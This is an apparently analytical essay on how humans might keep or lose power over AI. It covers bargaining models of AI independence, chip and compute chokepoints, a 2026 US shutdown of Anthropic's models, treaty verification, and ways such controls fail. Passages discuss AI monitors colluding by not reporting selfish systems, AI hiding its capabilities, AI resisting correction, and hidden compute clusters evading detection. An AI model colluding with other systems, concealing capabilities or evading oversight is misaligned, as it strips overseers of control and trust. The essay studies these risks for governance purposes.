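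The model divides one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, between humans, who receive a share *x*, and AI, which receives the rest. AI also makes each resource humans hold *s* times as productive. In Mohseni's calculations the human payoff is 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>, which rises with each extra resource, but by less each time. Before AI, humans had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same payoff when *sx* = 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*, which is a fifth if AI makes resources five times as productive.

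The AI's choice depends on its independence, θ, which is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. If it keeps every resource and people contribute nothing, it produces θ of its maximum. If people cooperate and receive the share *x*, it produces 1 − *x* of its maximum. An AI with no concern for people gains from the exchange only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will give up less than 1 − θ. People must also receive at least the share *m* that keeps their labour and institutions going, or else they have nothing to offer. An exchange that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

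θ < 1 − (the larger of *m* and 1/*s*).

With *s* = 5 and *m* no greater than 0.2, exchange fails once the AI's independence reaches 80%. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone would give up as much as 30% of the resources for human help, which is more than the 20% people need. At 90% independence, it would give up at most 10%, which is too little. If human labour and institutions needed 30% of the resources to keep going, exchange would fail at 70% independence.

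| AI independence | Largest share the AI would give up | Highest human payoff from exchange, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

These payoffs assume that *s* is 5 and that *m* is no larger than the share in each row. People may not have to accept the lowest payoffs, because they could turn down any offer worth less than what they would keep if bargaining failed.

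The AI's capability does not appear in the condition. A tenfold improvement multiplies both what the AI can produce with people and what it can produce without them, so the fraction it gains from cooperation stays the same. Capability is therefore distinct from power. People can keep their position through a very large rise in capability if the AI's independence stays low, but they can lose it through a small rise that makes the AI independent.

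People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures that damage, γ, as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full strength. People can then stay above their pre-AI standard only if 1/*s* is less than 1 − θ + γ. With *s* = 5, they must be able to threaten more than 10% of the AI's output if its independence, θ, is 0.9, and more than 20% if it is fully independent. Suppose they can threaten 30% today. If the AI's output triples and the damage they can do stays the same, they can threaten only 10%, which is no longer enough to protect them. A relationship sustained only by threats isn't mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better if there were no people.

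An AI that depends on people might still leave them worse off than before. The condition guarantees only that a good agreement exists, but the terms also depend on bargaining power, which for Mohseni includes patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working, or what they could keep without an agreement if that was more. With *s* = 5 and a subsistence share of 10%, people could get 62% of their former payoff while the AI still depended on them completely.

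### What happens at full independence

When θ reaches 1, people add nothing to the AI's output, and the AI can't use any resource they keep. An AI that doesn't care about them then gains nothing from their cooperation. If they also can't harm it, they get only what they can keep without an agreement. Mohseni writes this as (1 − δ) of their pre-AI payoff, where δ is the fraction they lose when bargaining fails.

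In this model, δ measures how far people fall, from 0, where the AI takes nothing and they live as they did before, to 1, where they lose everything. δ could be large even without a war, because an AI could impoverish people by outbidding them for land and energy in ordinary markets. Mohseni does not derive the size of δ, so the model shows when people lose their protection but not how much they then lose.

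The remaining protection is alignment, which Mohseni represents as the weight α that the AI gives to human welfare when it chooses. An α of 0 means that it gives human welfare no weight, and 1 means that it cares about nothing else. At full independence, the relationship can benefit both sides only if α is greater than

*κ*(1/*s*) ÷ (*κ*(1/*s*) + 0.63),

where *κ* is the AI's capability. With *s* = 5, the required weight is about 0.24 when *κ* is 1, 0.76 when it is 10, and 0.97 when it is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units for the two sides' payoffs. The trend holds in any fixed units as long as the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's, because leaving people their share then costs the AI ever more of its own goal.

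This standard also has to hold for many systems at once. If one kind of AI leaves people a fifth of its resources and another keeps everything, the selfish kind grows faster. Human monitors can stop it from spreading by catching selfish systems and taking their resources. They must catch at least a fifth of these systems if they take everything each one has, or at least 40% if they take half. This defence can fail when AI systems do the monitoring, because selfish monitors may not report others like themselves. For example, if honest monitors caught 80% of selfish systems and took half of what they held, selfish systems would take over once they made up more than half of the population.

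### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves these results only for the model, and several of the premises that make it worrying are assumptions about the real world:

- AI independence rises as capability rises.
- The damage people can do shrinks compared with what AI can produce.
- AI gains bargaining power, and people lose more when bargaining fails.
- More capable AI gets ever more value from each extra resource, compared with what people would get from it. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect needs it, but the independence condition doesn't.
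- AI systems that keep more resources spread faster than those that keep fewer.

How far human power falls depends most on the first assumption. It is plausible, since developers are trying to automate research and other work, and robots could eventually maintain the chip supply chain. Epoch's results suggest that models were still far from doing AI research independently, even though it happens mostly on computers and so should be easier to automate than mining or construction. But nobody has measured θ for the whole economy. People could also misjudge it, because in Mohseni's model a capable AI may gain by hiding what it can do.

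Most of the results also treat AI systems as one bargaining party and people as another. Competition between AI systems would raise the human share, since each would bid for human help. But none would bid more than the help was worth, so the human share still could not exceed 1 − θ, which falls to zero when AI systems are fully independent of people.

### Arguments for a shallow decline

Mohseni discusses the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Smith relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it makes sense to give a task to a less able worker when the abler one has something more valuable to do. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $1,000 worth of chip designs or ten legal letters, and a person can write one letter an hour. Each letter the AI writes then costs $100 in lost chip design, so the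 AI's owner would gain by paying a person any amount less than $100 to write it instead.

This works only while computing is scarce. If companies can build more of it until an hour of computing, enough to write ten letters, costs $5, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents a letter. Economists who model full automation also find that wages fall to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. Smith allows an exception if more energy means more computing, because it could then be profitable to starve people and use the energy for AI. Comparative advantage still keeps θ below 1, because people add something. But to keep their former standard of living in Mohseni's example, they must add more than a fifth of the AI's output and be hard to replace with other people.

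New human tasks are a better reason to expect a shallow decline. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that economies can keep creating work for people as machines take over older tasks, and Mohseni accepts that dependence on people need never end if this continues. Mohseni's counterexample is the horse. The number of horses in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People can learn new work far more easily than horses could, but new tasks would protect them only if AI could not learn the same tasks just as quickly. Better training may improve AI's judgment and creativity, which were the main things Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

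OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that people have a lasting advantage because they care about other people. Many people would no doubt still prefer a human nurse or musician. That preference would keep human work valuable to human customers, but the customers would need income, and their preferences would give an indifferent AI no reason to leave them resources.

AI systems may also have limited wants. In 2024 Matthew Barnett argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that an AI able to get what it wants without touching human property would leave people no worse off. Growth could make this easier. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1% of them, and exchange could survive until independence reached 0.99. If human productivity rose as fast as AI capability, the required alignment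 would stop rising. In the earlier example, it would stay at 0.76 if *s* grew from 5 to 50 while *κ* grew from 10 to 100.

But people with 1% of the world's resources could be as comfortable as they were before AI and still be unable to resist if the AI's aims changed. Mohseni would count that as no decline in living standards, and Copeland as a very deep decline in power.

Many people also value being able to correct AI systems. Mohseni shows that if they value this enough, even an AI with limited wants needs some concern for them, because accepting correction puts its own goal at risk. The better the oversight, the more concern the AI needs. If people weigh control and consumption equally and the AI is fully achieving its goal, the minimum level of concern (α) is about 0.17 when correction would succeed 10% of the time and 0.64 when it would succeed 90% of the time.

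The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects the idea of AI as a rival to humans, because he expects people to set its goals however intelligent it becomes. His view fits the present reasonably well. Human researchers still control the work at Anthropic and mainly use AI as an assistant. If AI remains a tool, its owners will hold the power. Mohseni's α then represents how much those owners care about other people, and the same calculations apply.

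Law might restrain either the owners or the AI. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from their property under laws that everyone accepts, and Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Rich people today mostly respect the property of poorer people, including those whose work they don't need, partly because courts and police can punish them if they don't. Mohseni replies that once people have no leverage, another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself would have to enforce the law. Legal protection would then depend on alignment.

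### A decline without a conflict

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to take it from them. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human work and thought. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need employees. When AI can do this work more cheaply, these institutions lose a reason to pay attention to what most people want.

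Humanity could lose power to AI entirely through sensible decisions. A company replaces some of its staff because its competitors have done so. A government that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies listens more to them and less to voters. Each change may make goods cheaper or services better, and none would justify an emergency response on its own. But the changes reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to win political protection, and without that protection they lose more economic power.

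Mohseni supports this argument with research by the political scientist Michael Ross on oil-producing states. Governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one, so strong institutions can outlast the economic dependence that once supported them. Norwegians still staffed their own government, army and businesses, though, while a fully automated state wouldn't need its citizens to do those jobs.

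The losses would also be uneven. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls what AI depends on stays above its pre-AI standard until AI is almost independent, while everyone else needs protection much earlier. People could be better off on average than before AI, even though most were worse off.

A decline of this kind could be as deep as defeat in a war, but people would have a much weaker motive to prevent it. German leaders in 1914 could point to Russian railways and army divisions as signs of a growing threat. People slowly losing influence to automated institutions might see their incomes rise for years, and those best placed to stop the process would often be profiting from it. If people did decide to fight, they would have no enemy army to attack, because human governments and companies would be making the decisions that weakened them.

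## What humans control: chips, training and deployment

Even a slow and peaceful loss of power to AI would require chips, electricity and money, all of which people now own. In Copeland's terms, people hold AI's potential power, whereas Russia held its own potential power when Germany feared it in 1914.

By this measure humanity looks much more like the United States of 1945, which controlled some of what the Soviet Union needed to grow. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint agency to buy up the world's uranium, and Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. But Soviet geologists found ore in Central Asia, mines in occupied eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied more, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. AI has no territory of its own where it could find another supply, and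 while that remains true, people have more control over AI's growth than Truman had over the Soviet Union's.

In another respect, humanity is worse placed than Truman's government, which could choose containment by itself and wanted Soviet power to grow slowly. The owners of AI's inputs are mostly competing companies that profit when AI grows.

By Epoch AI's count, five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google leads with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The best-known developers mostly rent their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five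 best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Rules for the five largest owners would therefore cover more of the world's AI compute than rules for those five developers, which would probably miss over half of it.

### Making and selling chips

The AI chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers at its earliest stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the main bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory these chips need. According to Epoch AI's figures, chips designed by Nvidia provide most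 of the world's AI compute, although Google relies mainly on its own.

The Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments can therefore greatly affect the supply of AI chips with a few decisions. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship one of its most advanced machines to China. Withholding a machine reduces chip output only years later, and chips already in use keep running. But the effect lasts, because a factory keeps producing chips, while each AI chip is useful for only a few years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict sales of equipment more tightly than sales of chips. The main cost is lost business for the equipment makers. China has responded by building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

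A ban on chip sales takes effect sooner because it stops the next shipment. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers export controls the most fully operational way of enforcing AI rules through hardware, and cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's judgement that they have been "mostly successful" despite some re-export through third countries. But the controls give the seller no way to check who uses a chip after the sale, or what for.

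These successes are also weak evidence that governments could slow AI as a whole, because the US designed the controls to hold back China. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips it can't sell in China to data centres in the US.

### Data centres and training runs

A government can act on chips that companies have already installed in its country. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of power, and Scher and colleagues think that authorities could locate them within days or weeks. Officials could then inspect them or switch them off. Cloud companies can act even faster, and they already routinely suspend customers' accounts. But a suspended customer can move to another provider or country, and a company with its own hardware doesn't need a provider. Switching off whole data centres would also end services that people use every day.

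Stopping a training run disrupts the public less than shutting down a model already in use, because nobody depends on the unfinished model yet. It is also easier than controlling the model after training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government therefore has to watch a small number of very large sites before the model is trained, but afterwards it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

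Existing rules on training are mild. The European Union's AI Act requires developers who use more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither banned training runs above a certain size. According to Ansari, both relied on developers' own figures, and no government has an independent technical way to check them.

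In data centres whose operators cooperated, one set of programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the method against a developer trying to disguise its work.

### Release and continued access

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can restrict access to a finished model. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the ban.

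According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which raised fears that hackers could use it. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

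On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It relaxed the controls further on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In return for the relaxed controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

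The government took a model offline within hours and needed no new law or court order to do so. Anthropic said the model had hundreds of millions of users. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

The government acted quickly, but its legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada soon sued to overturn the order. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

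The case was also an easy one. Anthropic obeyed at once and could cut off access centrally. A company that refused, or moved its work abroad, would be harder to stop. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer no longer controls a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products, so the order did not test how long the public would tolerate losing AI altogether. It also restricted access to two models without banning the training of better ones, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Finally, the government was worried about people misusing the models, so the episode provides no evidence about how a capable AI with its own aims would respond to a shutdown.

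Withholding a new model is easier than withdrawing one, because no customers rely on it yet. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. The June executive order expressly denied creating a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that one now exists in practice, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but objects that this process had no published criteria or deadlines. The process depended on companies deciding that resistance would hurt them more than compliance.

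### A regime that combines the levers

Each of these measures leaves a gap that another could close. A ban on chip sales would not affect chips already in use, for example, and a search of existing data centres would miss chips made later. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would combine all the measures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, as does Barnett, and they believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement would pause the training of more capable models but let people keep using existing ones.

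Its rules for new training depend on the number of operations:

- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup>, training would be illegal, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology.

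Further training of existing models would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. These limits are strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025, and the European threshold is ten times higher still, at 10<sup>25</sup>. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more capability from each operation.

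To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of chips into declared, monitored sites. A cluster would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips. Big data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move, and their owners would then use them remotely.

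The cut-off is based on how long illegal training would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would need a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. The same calculation gives training times for larger hidden clusters, which readers can compare with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily authorities could find those clusters.

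| H100-equivalents in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | Poor |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very good |

A cheater with 1,000 hidden chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks and might escape notice. This would matter less if dangerous models needed far more training than the limit allows. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. The agreement's safety margin therefore depends on how quickly better methods reduce the computation a dangerous model needs.

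Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to its declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the data centres, they could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would hinder training more than running a model because training needs much more communication. The chips would stay switched off if these measures did not give enough assurance.

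The agreement would also ban some research, since better methods could make models more capable without more chips. This ban would be harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Experiments of that size would easily fit in a cluster that the agreement leaves unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more hardware to test its ideas.

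Scher therefore suggests watching researchers as well as chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments could interview them, pay whistleblowers, station auditors at AI companies, and run sting operations against anyone recruiting for a secret project. Scher estimates that a credible ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate assumes that people do the research. AI systems that could do it themselves would be much easier to copy and hide.

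Other arms agreements show that governments can run inspections on this scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. But methods that work for uranium may not work for software, and Scher and colleagues accept that these precedents show only that such a system is feasible. In 2025 they thought their proposed system would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also conceded that governments lacked the political will and that the system would have major drawbacks, including the loss of better AI, expense for industry, and the risk that inspectors would learn military or commercial secrets.

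### What on-chip controls could verify

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could provide reliable evidence. Ansari reviews twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that most of those available now work from outside the chip, such as billing records, power meters, site inspections and export controls. Controls inside the chip are at very different stages of development.

Checking a chip's location is closest to practical use. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the answers.

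Measuring how much computation a chip has done is harder. The H100 has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposed design would place 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each circuit would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out unless a regulator sent a new licence. The circuits could therefore limit a training run and act as an off switch. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use, a total of five and a half to eight years.

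Inspectors would also want to know what a training run involved. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether it produces the next copy. Researchers have designed such schemes but have not yet made them both secure and efficient. The H100 can also run work in a sealed environment and certify what ran there, but the versions Ansari reviewed could not do this across many chips at once, as large training runs would require.

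The controls a treaty most needs are thus the least mature. Ansari thinks they need only be tamper-evident, meaning inspectors could tell if someone had interfered, because no chip can resist every attack by a government that possesses it. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about timing, and think technicians could add controls to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. But better engineering would not settle who should hold the off switch. Whoever held it could threaten every country that relied on those chips, and Ansari expects many governments to refuse for that reason.

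### Who holds the leverage

Mohseni's model helps explain why it matters who holds an input. If an AI would lose 40 units of output without some input, and only one group of people supplies it, that group can bargain for up to 40. Now suppose two identical groups supply it, and each would have 5 units if it made no deal. If one asks for 20, the other can offer the same input for 19, and they keep undercutting each other until the winner gets barely more than 5. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. An AI's dependence on people therefore gives a group leverage to protect itself only if that group controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI can't get from anyone else.

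By this reasoning, being the only supplier gives a company more power than having a large market share. A chipmaker that ASML turns away has nowhere else to buy the most advanced machines, but a developer that Microsoft turns away can try Amazon or Google. Most workers have even less power, because an employer can usually replace one with another.

Suppliers can regain leverage by acting together, whether by choice or because a government makes them. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would do this, because the United States and China would jointly decide who could use large clusters and for what. The United States could do part of this alone, because the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute are all American.

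But government control of AI is not control by humanity as a whole. In June 2026, a few officials decided who could use Fable 5, under an order that the public could not read. The Center for American Progress warns that a president with this power could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

Those who control a chokepoint could also choose not to use it. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia earn more as AI grows, so they have little reason to refuse a sale unless a government forces them to. The governments best able to force them also want their own countries to lead in AI.

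## How that control could be lost

People can still slow AI down because only a handful of companies make the best chips and training a leading model takes a site too large to hide. Either condition could change. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they needed it. If that happened, humanity's loss of power would become inevitable in the stronger sense, because policy could no longer stop it.

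### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett starts from an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which limits the size of training runs and keeps large clusters of chips under inspection. Such an agreement could fail if governments can't find the chips, if dangerous models no longer need large training runs, if someone has already made a dangerous model, or if governments won't act. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help build a model that could, or be modified into such a model. This definition is broad enough to include a model that could automate AI research but was otherwise harmless.

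Barnett also rates how hard each loss would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tracking | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new chip production | None |
| Erosion of thresholds | None | Developers spread training across many small sites; research bans fail | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer |
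| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can keep itself running |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; enforcement is weak | Society depends on AI; geopolitics changes | None |

The five losses in the last column all involve knowledge or software, which people can easily copy and can't reliably destroy. Once researchers know a better training method, for example, a government can't remove that knowledge the way it can seize a smuggled chip.

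These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, favours a halt. Some are debatable. For example, Barnett calls a refusal to accept inspectors reversible, presumably because a government can change its mind. But the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons for almost four decades before they let each other's inspectors into missile sites.

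A reversible failure can also cause an irreversible one. Barnett says eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to someone developing a dangerous model. If states refused inspections for three years and then accepted them, the inspectors might arrive after someone had trained such a model. Barnett sees no clear point of no return on any pathway, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do.

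### Why training is easier to restrain than use

A leading model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so it becomes much harder to control once it exists. If eight chips can run one copy, the 100,000 chips that trained the model could run 12,500 copies, and anyone else with the model and eight chips could run one more. A government would have to watch every machine with eight such chips, unless it could be sure that no copy had escaped.

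A developer that deleted every copy of its model could not prove this to a foreign government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save it at intervals.

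Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very probably run on a cluster too small for the agreement to monitor. Today's largest open models are only slightly too big for such a cluster. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The largest cluster the agreement wouldn't monitor, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory. But a compressed copy of Kimi K3 might fit, and smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

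### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run needs *N* chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the run will need *N* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup> chips after *t* years. Going from 100,000 chips to 100, a thousandfold reduction, therefore takes log 1,000 ÷ log *g* years, which is 6.3 years if *g* is 3 and 1.7 years if *g* is 60.

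| Yearly reduction | Years until 100 chips are enough | Years until 16 are enough | Years until one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

These figures assume that everything else stays equal, including chip speed and the length of the training run. Faster chips would shorten the times, and a secret project could use fewer chips by training for longer. Barnett thinks controls on computing will probably stop working once a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

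The same arithmetic applies to the agreement's legal limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A dangerous model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fit under that limit after 4.2 years if the computation required fell by a factor of 3 each year, after two years at a factor of 10, and after just over one year at a factor of 60. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more harmless work. Better monitoring may also arrive too late. The on-chip controls that Ansari reviews would take five and a half to eight years to develop and install widely. At a factor of 10, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than one by then.

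### Why the estimates differ so widely

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

Much of this spread comes from poor data. An estimate needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, but companies often keep training compute secret, and most capability tests become too easy within a few years to show a long trend. One common method measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen. With only a few models at each level, a coincidence can outweigh the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about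 244 million, in a year.

The other main method fits a statistical model to all the data at once, so its result depends on the model's assumptions. One such study assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A critic calculated that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Barnett's upper figure of 60 is better treated as the edge of the range than as a likely value. It comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to calculate a rate for each level of capability, then averaged the rates using subjective weights. The median of those rates is 16, and Scher's forecast for the following year was 20. The lower figure of 3 comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023 that covered only pre-training, the first and usually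 largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 or 4.

Researchers also disagree about which gains to count. Epoch AI suspects that most of them come from better training data. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. A secret project could use distillation to copy an existing model with little compute, but not to reach a capability that no model yet has, because someone has to train the larger model first. Estimates that include distillation may therefore exaggerate how soon a small cluster could produce the world's first dangerous model.

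Copying probably can't explain all the progress, because the leading models are improving too and have few better models to learn from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly factor at about 6 overall and about 9 among the leading models. Both figures are very uncertain, and the overall estimate ranges from 1 to 50.

### Whether progress would slow without large experiments

A ban on large training runs would also end large experiments, and some of the measured progress may depend on them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new kinds of language model at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that trend continued to 10<sup>23</sup>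 operations, the advantage would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of the gain came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas came from using a few old ones on more and more chips. Progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, and a small secret project would gain less from the best methods than a large company does.

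But the largest of these experiments used only 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the result for 10<sup>23</sup> comes from extending the trend 100,000-fold. Epoch AI also points out that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely explanation, and developers might be able to keep improving data without huge training runs. Scher notes that the public evidence doesn't establish how far a shortage of computing holds back AI research.

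According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. If methods also become 10 times as efficient each year, the combined effect is roughly equivalent to a 50-fold yearly increase in computing. Freezing the size of training runs would reduce that yearly gain to 10-fold if research continued as before, and to less if research depends on large runs. The proposed agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips.

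AI could undermine those limits by doing the research itself. A model that could automate research might find better methods while running on existing chips, without any new training run. According to Scher, intensive monitoring of AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

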